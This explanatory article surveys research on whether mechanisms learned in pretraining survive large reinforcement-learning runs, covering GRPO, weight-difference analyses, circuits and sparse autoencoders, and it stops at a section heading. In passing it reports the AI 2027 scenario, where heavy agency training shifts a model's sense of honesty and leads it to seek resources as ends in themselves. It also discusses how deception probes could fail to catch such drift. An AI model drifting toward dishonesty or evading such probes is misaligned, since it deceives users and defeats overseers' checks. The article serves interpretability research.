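# What evidence could settle whether pretrained mechanisms persist through frontier-scale reinforcement learning

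## What does it mean for a pretrained mechanism to persist, and why is it disputed?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a product such as an assistant or a coding agent. One part of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token prediction on example answers written by people or other models. In another part, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

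Predicting text well requires many internal mechanisms. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can hardly continue without some version of the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication. Continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each of them wants. A base model therefore already has many mechanisms when post-training begins, and the dispute is over what RL does to them. In the open models that researchers have looked inside, RL mostly reuses existing mechanisms. But those models received little RL, and some commercial runs now use more compute for RL than for pretraining, so it remains an open question whether reuse continues at that scale.

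### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large RL run in unusual detail. One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with RL directly from a base model, without SFT, so any difference between the two models comes from RL. The run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks.

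A step began with 32 questions whose answers a program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, or rollouts. Fixed rules then scored every rollout, with one reward for a correct final answer and another of equal weight for keeping the reasoning inside prescribed tags. The quality of the reasoning itself earned nothing. Then came the comparison that gives the method its name. The advantage $A_i$ of a rollout is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

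$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Say that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and count 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The weights then move so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}$$

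where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With a positive advantage it pays to raise $\rho_i$, with a negative one to lower it. The clip removes the payoff once the ratio has moved by $\varepsilon$ in the rewarded direction, so that one lucky batch cannot wrench the model about. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$, which DeepSeek set at 0.001, is the price of drifting.

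If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. RL of this kind can only reward what the model already does occasionally, which is one reason people expect it to reuse mechanisms from pretraining. But it strongly reinforces rare successes (one right attempt in 16 has an advantage of almost 4). DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so for most of the run's 10,400 steps (about 5.3 million rollouts in all), the penalty tied the model to a recent version of itself rather than to the base model. Many small changes could therefore add up to a large departure from the base model.

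Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have become reliable at something it could already do, or it may have acquired a new way of doing it. Determining which requires examining the model's internals as well as its accuracy.

### A mechanism, and how to tell that it has persisted

A mechanism is an internal computation that causes a behaviour. Researchers describe mechanisms in terms of features and circuits. When a model processes a token, its activity in each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a recognisable concept. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. The components that matter most below are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

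In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly can switch to a wrong answer when the prompt includes a hint such as "I think the answer is B." To find the circuit responsible, they replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with the output that head gives when the prompt has no hint. Some heads, which they call readers, attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. Others, which they call writers, attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads together undid 69% to 92% of the switched answers across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight undid at most 8%.

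Post-training made this behaviour appear in chat format, but the circuit behind it already existed in the base model. In chat format, assistants give in to hints and most base models don't, but most base models can barely answer in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Given the same questions as plain text, base models often give in. Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the finished assistant, which went on giving in about as much as before, so the difference between the two models isn't in those weights. A single direction can reproduce much of that difference. When they took the difference between the SFT model's and the base model's activations at one layer and added it to the base model in chat format, the base model gave in to 87% of the hints, compared with 78% for the SFT model. It also became worse at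 the questions than the SFT model, so the match is rough.

Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, from just before and just after RL, the last training stage, in two openly documented pipelines. The hint influenced the model more after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons. They then ran each checkpoint using the attention patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers only. For the suggested-answer hint, this swap moved the hint's influence on each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other. RL seems to have strengthened a mechanism that formed in pretraining.

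Persistence means that the RL-trained model still does its work through mechanisms already present in the base model. The swap is a good example, but a small one, covering one pair of checkpoints per pipeline, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The results also missed several of the pass-or-fail criteria that Gupta and colleagues had set beforehand. They claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified, and it may have built others.

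### Four hypotheses

If a model can do much more after a very large RL run than its base model could, there are four broad accounts of what happened inside it.

On the *reweighting* view, the only important change RL makes is to when and how strongly existing mechanisms operate. The hint circuit is the prime example. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, summarizes one line of work similarly: base models have the reasoning abilities, and RL-trained models learn when to use them. If this is right, a dictionary of features made from the base model should describe the RL-trained model almost as well, and the base model's circuits should account for nearly all of the RL-trained model's performance. Given enough attempts, the base model should also occasionally succeed at the tasks that the RL-trained model has newly learned to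 solve.

In *recombination*, training combines existing parts into a new procedure. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports something like this for backtracking, the habit reasoning models have of writing "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model made by distillation, which in this case meant training Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They computed a direction from the base model's activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking passage. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. The direction computed from the reasoning model was similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction), so both models seem to hold the same representation,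 but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. Because the reasoning model was trained by distillation, the result is not direct evidence about RL. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, and Ward and colleagues consider it one of several contributors to backtracking.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used RL to train a small model to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. They describe RL as building weak ingredients from the base model into reliable strategies, which requires the base model to have those ingredients already. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL carried a skill over to a new context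 only when pretraining had included some of that context, though about 1% was enough. If RL works by recombination, the trained model should have old features with new downstream effects, and old components with new connections between them.

*Addition* means that new mechanisms form beside the old ones, which keep working. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example, though again from fine-tuning rather than RL. Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. In the base model, Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that on its own matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. Versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, and the same 72 heads inside them, with all other heads neutralised, scored 72% to 73%. A fresh search of the tuned models found circuits of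 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. By these numbers, somewhat under half of the improvement comes from the old heads doing the same job better, and the rest depends on the added heads. The paper's title emphasises reuse, but the circuit also more than doubled in size, which counts as addition.

In *replacement*, the old mechanism stops producing the behavior and a different one takes over. No study described here shows this outright, but Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured partial loss in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and used a method that learns which heads matter for the task. The circuit contained about 68% of the original circuit's heads after RL and about 52% after SFT. Because the original circuit covered 51.6% of all the heads in the model, a random circuit of the same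 size would contain about half of the original's heads. The RL figure is therefore clearly above chance, while the SFT figure is only slightly above its chance level of 46%. The starting model was also not a base model, since it had already been through instruction training. The study does show that persistence comes in degrees, and that a percentage of surviving heads is hard to interpret without a chance baseline.

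The four accounts differ most sharply in what should happen when someone interferes with the model:

| Hypothesis | Features | Circuits | The base model's circuit, left to work alone in the RL-trained model | The RL-trained model with that circuit switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The same, at different strengths | The same components and connections | Recovers nearly all the performance | Fails |
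| Recombination | The same, some with new effects | Old components, new connections | Performs the sub-steps but not the whole procedure | Fails |
| Addition | The old ones and some new ones | The old circuit and new components | Recovers part of the performance | Keeps part of the performance |
| Replacement | Old ones idle or gone | Other components do the work | Recovers little | Hardly suffers |

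These are pure types, and a real model may well mix them. In a single run, RL could strengthen hint-following, recombine the parts behind backtracking, and create a new mechanism for operating a computer. Only reweighting counts as full persistence. Recombination preserves the parts but not the procedure, and how reassuring that is depends on why one wanted the mechanism to persist.

### Why expect reuse

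The fullest argument for reuse concerns mechanisms for simulating characters. It comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because text is full of people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and a chatbot's user interacts mostly with that character. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think this account will explain most of what an assistant does.

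One possibility is that post-training teaches little that is new. On this view, which is common among developers, a base model can already write good code but often doesn't, because much of the code in the world is bad and the model predicts accordingly. Post-training then makes it write good code more often. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In some work, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in the pretraining data, which is consistent with this view. In other work, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to acquire the ability from scratch, which is evidence against it. The survey by Hu and colleagues reports similarly mixed results for RL. In one set of experiments, the base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get many attempts at each problem, while in another the RL-trained version finds solutions that the base model never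 produces.

The other reason is that reuse is the easiest way to fit the training data. A network that can simulate many kinds of agents with many kinds of goals has a general-purpose mechanism for agency, which needs only specific goals and beliefs. Almost all post-training data consists of dialogues in which the model should behave as a knowledgeable and decent person might. Training by small adjustments to the weights also probably favours adapting an existing mechanism over building a new one from scratch. Marks and colleagues compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, in which evolution adapted the same set of bones to many purposes.

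Later work partly supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions representing character traits form very early in pretraining, and that a direction taken from a base checkpoint still steers the fully post-trained model. The evidence covers four traits in two families of open models. It shows that these directions can still influence the model's behavior, but it doesn't rule out that other mechanisms also control it.

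Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as companies scale up post-training, since more training gives models more room to learn things from scratch. They are less sure about the second, but say it might fail if models were trained on tasks unlike anything a person does, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. They also report that during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, they did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide to how models behave. This deserves some weight because few people see as much of such models, but it is only an impression of how they behave. A model could keep acting like a familiar character while its underlying circuits changed a good deal. It could also keep the mechanisms behind its character while RL built new ones for mathematics. Marks and colleagues also point out that current tools may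 find reused features more easily than new ones.

### Why doubt it

RL can build capabilities without a pretrained model, so it isn't limited to eliciting existing ones. Marks and colleagues give the example of Silver and colleagues, who in 2017 trained networks to superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go. The networks started from random weights and had no human games to learn from, so all of their competence came from RL.

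It is unclear how far this result carries over to language models. A random network has no mechanisms to reuse, so the result cannot show whether RL keeps or replaces mechanisms that already work. The training signal also differs. When a very weak player plays itself, one side still wins often enough for learning to start. A language model with random weights that made 16 attempts at an AIME problem would produce gibberish and score zero every time, so by the arithmetic above it would learn nothing at any step. RL on language tasks can get started because of the base model. It is disputed whether the base model also determines where RL ends up, and the board games do show that enough RL can take a network very far from its starting point.

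*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, describes RL substantially changing what pretraining produced. In the scenario, pretraining gives the model what it calls author-simulator circuitry, flexible machinery for imitating whoever might have written a text. Alignment training then hard-codes the inputs to that machinery so that it always simulates a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, which is close to the persona selection model. Agency training, which is RL on long and difficult tasks, begins to change the assistant's identity. Its concept of honesty shifts until convenient phrasing no longer counts as a lie, and the balance between honesty and helpfulness changes. At first, the model pursues subgoals such as acquiring resources only as means, working out each time how they serve the user. Because that reasoning takes computation, training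 gradually removes it, and the model comes to pursue the subgoals as ends in themselves. A later model gets far more agency training, and the assistant's identity changes "until it is unrecognizable". In this account, the size of the effect depends on the amount of agency training relative to pretraining.

*AI 2027* presents the passage as speculation, and no experiment supports its individual steps. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had forced themselves to pick one specific outcome for the AIs' goals, and recalled giving that outcome perhaps 10% or 20%. That estimate covers one exact set of goals, so it doesn't make the broader claim that heavy RL distorts what pretraining built unlikely. The vividness of the story doesn't make that claim more likely either. The passage is useful here because it describes a process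 that researchers could look for.

A forum post, *how does reinforcement learning affect models* (2026), argues from models' visible reasoning that strong RL does more than select among human-like characters. A model that was only choosing among such characters should keep reasoning like a human, but under strong RL pressure a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to what the model is doing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a mild instance. The model trained by RL alone mixed languages within a single chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency when training its successor. But odd text is poor evidence of new machinery, because a base model that has learned both English and Chinese can already mix them when nothing in the reward discourages it. The post's more useful contribution is the question of where the transition lies, if weak RL selects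 among characters and strong RL does something else.

The forelimb comparison turns out to suit both sides. A bat's wing has the same bones as the forelimb of its ancestor, and an anatomist can match them one by one. Someone who knew only the ancestor would still have no idea that the animal can fly. The distortion in *AI 2027* is like that, since every stage grows out of the one before and nothing arrives from outside. So it isn't enough, for persistence, that the same heads or directions can still be found. They have to do the same job, which is why Prakash and colleagues, having found the old heads at work in the tuned models, went on to test what each group of heads was passing along. (It was the position of the right object in the text, before and after tuning.)

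### What depends on the answer

Much of the hope of checking advanced models by examining their internals depends on pretrained mechanisms persisting. If a model that deceives its users represents deception in much the way it represents a lying character in a novel, developers can use a huge stock of existing text to find the pattern of activity that represents deception, and build a probe, a simple detector for that pattern. Anthropic already monitors such probes when it audits models before release. Marks and colleagues, who make this argument, add that bad behaviour should then have familiar causes, such as ambition or resentment, which narrows the search.

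If reinforcement learning replaces the pretrained mechanism, the probe measures a part of the model that no longer does anything. The distortion that *AI 2027* describes would be worse in one respect, because the probe for dishonesty would still respond, but to something that had drifted away from dishonesty. In the scenario, bottom-up attempts to understand the model's internals fail. Probes for treachery do raise warnings, but the company can't tell them from false alarms.

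Forecasts and remedies also depend on persistence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on a model's character, because the relevant directions form there and last. Gupta and colleagues suggest that fixing one circuit might correct several biases. Both proposals assume that mechanisms found in the base model, or after a modest amount of RL, will still control the model's behavior after much more RL.

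### What would count as settling it

Settling the question means finding observations that the rival hypotheses predict with very different probabilities. It doesn't require certainty, which isn't available. The ratio $P(E \mid H_1)\,/\,P(E \mid H_2)$ measures how strongly an observation $E$ favors hypothesis $H_1$ over hypothesis $H_2$. When the ratio is near 1, even an impressive experiment does little to resolve the dispute.

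Many published findings have a likelihood ratio near 1 for at least some pairs of hypotheses, so they do little to distinguish them. Reweighting, recombination and addition all predict that a base-model feature will still exist after RL, so finding one counts against replacement but doesn't separate the other three. A higher benchmark score fits all four. Switching off the base model's circuit in the RL-trained model is more informative, because reweighting predicts collapse and replacement predicts almost no effect. Separating reweighting from recombination requires a different test, such as tracing whether a feature has the same downstream effects as it had in the base model, which is roughly what Ward and colleagues did for backtracking. Writing the predictions down first also helps, because researchers can otherwise adjust a flexible hypothesis to fit nearly any result, and a result that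 would have fit either way isn't evidence for it.

Scale also matters, because the disputed claim is about models that have had at least as much RL as pretraining. A model that has had only a little RL will resemble its base whether or not pretrained mechanisms persist through the large runs, so even a perfect demonstration of reuse in such a model does little to settle the dispute. Tracking how the resemblance changes as RL continues can distinguish the two hypotheses.

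## How do a model's weights change over a reinforcement learning run?

The cheapest way to compare a base model with its RL-trained version is to subtract one from the other. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, several to a layer, and each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. If $W_0$ is such a matrix in the base model and $W_t$ is the same matrix after $t$ steps of RL, the weight difference is

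$$\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$$

A series of checkpoints gives a weight difference for each saved step, so it shows how the weights changed during the run as well as their total change. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's requires no prompts and no prior guess about which mechanism to look for. But it produces billions of small unlabelled numbers, which researchers usually summarise with singular value decomposition (SVD).

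### Singular value decomposition

SVD writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term takes the component of the incoming activity $h$ along a direction $v_i$ and adds a proportional amount of another direction, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The first term adds $\sigma_1 u_1 (v_1 \cdot h)$ to the output.

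The number of terms, $r$, is the rank of the matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096. A rank-1 matrix of that size takes about 8,000 numbers to specify, compared with almost 17 million for an arbitrary one. Researchers usually measure the size of an update by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which also equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$.

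### One direction per matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how many of these terms the gains from RL depend on. Most of their models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. For each matrix, they computed $\Delta W$, kept only the first term, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model kept 99.17% of the RL-trained model's reasoning performance. It lagged slightly at early checkpoints and caught up later.

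The result also held for a task quite unlike school mathematics. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model through self-play at Kuhn poker, a much simplified form of poker. Its win rate against one of Google's small Gemini models rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. The version with only the first terms had a win rate of 62%.

When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answer, its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. Those tokens cover roughly the opening sentence ("Alright, I have this geometry problem..."), so the base model must already have had most of the ability to finish the solution, as the reweighting hypothesis predicts.

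By contrast, after the same treatment, an SFT model kept 2.5% of its performance on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and a distilled model kept 1.5%. Their updates were also far larger than RL's. The paper's text describes the gap as one to two orders of magnitude, but the average norms in its table are further apart, at 0.01 for an RL run, 10.75 for SFT and 21.24 for distillation.

### What the rescaling does to the claim

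Before rescaling, the first term accounted for 19.3% of the norm of the RL update, so scaling it up to the full norm multiplied it by about five. (Cai and colleagues write "L2 norm", but *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the Frobenius norm for this step, which is the reading that makes sense.) When Cai and colleagues varied the scaling, performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, still about 3.6 times the term's original size.

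Pushing much harder along the strongest direction in each matrix gives about the same accuracy as the real update. This doesn't mean that RL changes only one direction per matrix, since over 96% of the update's squared norm lies outside that direction. The match in accuracy is rather odd, because the rescaled rank-1 update has a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the real one, which puts the rank-1 model about 1.3 times as far from the RL-trained model as the base model is.

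Rescaling also makes the comparison with SFT unfair. SFT's first term held 7.7% of its update's norm, so the procedure enlarged it thirteenfold, to match an update about a thousand times larger than RL's. The resulting model kept 2.5% of the fully trained model's performance. That is far worse than the base model, so the procedure evidently broke it, and we can't infer from this result how much of SFT's benefit lies along the first term. Distillation on the student's own attempts kept 56%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, kept 62%, which puts both between SFT and RL. Both also made much smaller updates than SFT, so rank-1 dominance may have as much to do with small updates as with RL.

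The rank limit also applies to each matrix separately. In a model with 36 layers and seven large matrices in each, "rank 1" means 252 separate changes, specified by a couple of million numbers. The changes act in sequence, so later ones can respond to the output of earlier ones. This is a tight limit for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the changes could still encode a new procedure.

### Is the path a straight line?

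Cai and colleagues also report that the leading direction evolves almost linearly over training, with an average $R^2$ of 0.914. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. But their fit relates the direction to accuracy and doesn't include training time. They used partial least squares, which searches thousands of coordinates for a combination that tracks the checkpoints' accuracy. Because there are far fewer checkpoints than coordinates, this method will produce an $R^2$ close to 1 even on random directions, so the 0.914 by itself is little evidence of a linear trend.

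Forecasts are a better test. AlphaRL uses early checkpoints to fit the relation between the weight update and accuracy, solves for the update at which accuracy should reach its target, and adds that update to the base model. Its reported errors in predicting later states are under 5%. In one run on Qwen3-8B, the average score over six benchmarks was 46.3 after 40% of training. AlphaRL raised it to 53.3 without further training, and the finished run reached 53.4. In a GRPO run, AlphaRL fell a little short, reaching 49.4 compared with 51.5 for the finished run. AlphaRL targets an accuracy rather than a training step, so these results show that moving the weights further in the early direction raises scores, but not whether training keeps moving them that way.

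*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a line to each weight's value against training step. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning a program can check the answers.) Across a dozen set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median $R^2$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. A random walk averages about 0.44 on such a fit, so the weights do seem to drift in a consistent direction. But the analysis left out weights that never changed, and its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comparison, at 0.43, used a learning rate a thousand times higher than is usual for RL.

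They argue that the weights drift because a right-or-wrong reward is a very noisy signal. Most of the update cancels out across batches, leaving a net movement along the average gradient of the base model's own successful attempts. They prove a version of this for a simplified GRPO. The proof assumes that the weights stay near the base model, and its error term grows with the distance travelled, so it is least informative about runs that move the weights furthest, which matter most here.

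They also found that linear extrapolation works only over a limited range. Extrapolating a 1.5-billion-parameter model from steps 0 and 300 improved its AIME 2024 accuracy up to a target of about step 900, and beyond that the forecasts got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small errors in the slope that grow with distance, but a curved path would produce the same result on this test.

The best evidence on whether the weights' path bends during training comes from *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They trained three Qwen models for 500 steps each, until accuracy levelled off, and saved the weights at every step. For each weight matrix, they flattened the differences into long rows, one per step, then stacked the rows and applied SVD. "Rank 1" here refers to the stack rather than to the change in the weight matrix. The leading component is a pattern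 of change across the whole matrix, and that pattern can have any rank. Its coefficient at each step measures how far the model has moved along the pattern. For most matrices, a straight line fits the coefficient over training with an $R^2$ above 0.98.

Their method, RELEX, extends that line. From the first 75 steps of the smallest model's run, it predicted weights for step 500 that scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the real checkpoint. But the predicted change in the weights was much less accurate. Its cosine similarity with the true change fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, when it was also 2.7 times too large.

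A random walk would give much the same figures. If every step moved the weights an equal distance in a new random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the leading coefficient would rise along a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. A RELEX forecast from 75 steps would have a cosine similarity with the true position of about 0.78 at step 100 and 0.35 at step 500, and would end up about 2.5 times too large. Most of the movement in that run, measured by size, may therefore be noise. It can't all be noise, because accuracy rose by 23 points and extrapolating pure noise wouldn't have improved the model. A small steady drift combined with much larger random movement would explain both the figures and the accuracy gain, and Wei and colleagues describe their projection as a filter that removes noise.

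When extended to step 1,000, some forecasts still scored well, but others scored far worse. One forecast for the 8-billion-parameter model, made from 50 steps of training, scored 22.7%, well below the base model's 73.9%. The real runs ended at step 500, so there are no real checkpoints at step 1,000 for comparison. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that linear forecasts failed much sooner, with a fit to the first 10 checkpoints failing to predict more than half of the parameter updates over the next 5.

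All of these runs were short compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which lasted 10,400 steps. Cai and colleagues give no step counts for their main runs, but they stopped training once the reward had failed to improve for five steps in a row. Wei and colleagues stopped at 500 steps, and the longest standard run that Wang and colleagues used as a comparison lasted 1,200. Whether a straight line fitted to the short runs can be extrapolated to longer ones is a separate question, but a path that already departs from the line within 500 steps is a weak basis for doing so.

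### Few weights, almost every direction

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that changed across ten models and seven training algorithms, ignoring differences below $10^{-5}$. RL changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. The RL updates were still almost full rank, with over 99% of the maximum rank in the four models where they measured it.

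This finding is compatible with rank-1 dominance because the two measure different things. Rank counts every nonzero term in the decomposition, however small, while Cai and colleagues tested which term is enough to restore accuracy. By their figures, over 96% of the squared update lies outside the first term, which is more than enough to make the update full rank. (Rounding each entry separately would almost be enough to make it full rank.) An update can also be both sparse and full rank. For example, a matrix whose only nonzero entries fill its diagonal is extremely sparse but has the highest possible rank. The update in the rank-1 model isn't sparse, since $u_1 v_1^{\top}$ generally changes nearly every entry.

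Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained two models from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained models matched the fully trained ones to within $10^{-4}$ in every weight and scored at least as well on nearly all the tests, so the frozen weights did not need training. The set of changed weights also partly recurs with a different random seed. Two such runs shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

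Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mostly because the model trains on text it already finds likely. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. Removing gradient clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

The sparsity may simply be an artefact of numerical precision. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with a typical optimiser, that takes about 80 steps in the same direction.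 Meanwhile, a 32-bit master copy accumulates the changes that are too small to appear in the bfloat16 copy. The paper cites an earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training is done entirely in 32 bits.

On this account, the share of unchanged weights should fall as training continues. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that under 1% of stored weights change in any one step, consistently over 800 steps, but different weights may change at different steps. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share fell and then began to level off near 80%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a measure suited to bfloat16, finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, with the lowest figure coming from a deliberately prolonged run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero fits this account less well, since 86% of its weights were unchanged after a very long run. Mukherjee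 and colleagues acknowledge that all their models might be severely undertrained, though they think this unlikely.

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) reports that later experiments found the choice of optimiser also strongly affects update sparsity. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients keeps changing, whereas plain gradient descent barely changes it.

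Their own account starts from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a given weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x))^2\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average runs over the model's own responses. If nudging weight $i$ hardly changes those probabilities, $F_i$ is small. Zhang and colleagues show that the expected gradient $g_i$ in RL obeys

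$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

where $r$ is the reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, the first factor can't exceed one half, so a weight that barely affects the output gets almost no push, whatever the task. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they chose the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information before training and froze the rest. After 1,000 steps this gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and 5% of the weights gave 99%. Randomly chosen sets of the same size did much worse.

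This bears on persistence because Fisher information depends on the model and the prompts, not the reward. Pretraining decides which weights are sensitive, and RL then works mostly through those. Over 70% of the high-Fisher weights were still in that set at the end of the run. But the bound covers only a single step, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a gradient too small to matter in one step can add up over ten thousand steps.

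### What a weight difference can show

Weight differences are useful for ruling out extreme hypotheses. If a rank-1 change to each matrix reproduces the performance gain, RL needn't have built anything large to achieve it, and it is hard to believe that RL replaced the pretrained mechanisms wholesale in those runs. Weight differences are also easy to compute during training, so they can serve as a warning signal. If the weights' path turned sharply late in a run, that would be a reason to examine the model's internal mechanisms.

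However, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. A rank-1 update can act like an edit to one condition in a computer program that sends everything through a different branch. In a layer that Wang and colleagues examined, most of the change in output came from old weights acting on changed input, $W_0\,\Delta x$, as small adjustments in earlier layers accumulated. The old weights still performed the same multiplication, but we can't determine from the weight difference whether they still served the same function.

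A large weight change can also leave a computation intact. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with the matching rows of one weight matrix and columns of the next, produces a model with very different weights but identical behavior. Distillation is a more realistic example. It made the largest updates in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, yet Ward and colleagues found much the same backtracking direction in a model before and after distillation.

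We would therefore expect reweighting to produce a tiny, sparse, nearly straight update, but recombination could produce one too, by letting an old component use a feature it didn't use before. Telling them apart requires running text through the models from before and after reinforcement learning and comparing their features and circuits.

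## How do features and circuits change over a reinforcement learning run?

The usual tool for comparing features across checkpoints is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activity vector $x$, a common design computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

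TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how active that feature is. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

### Dictionaries without common labels

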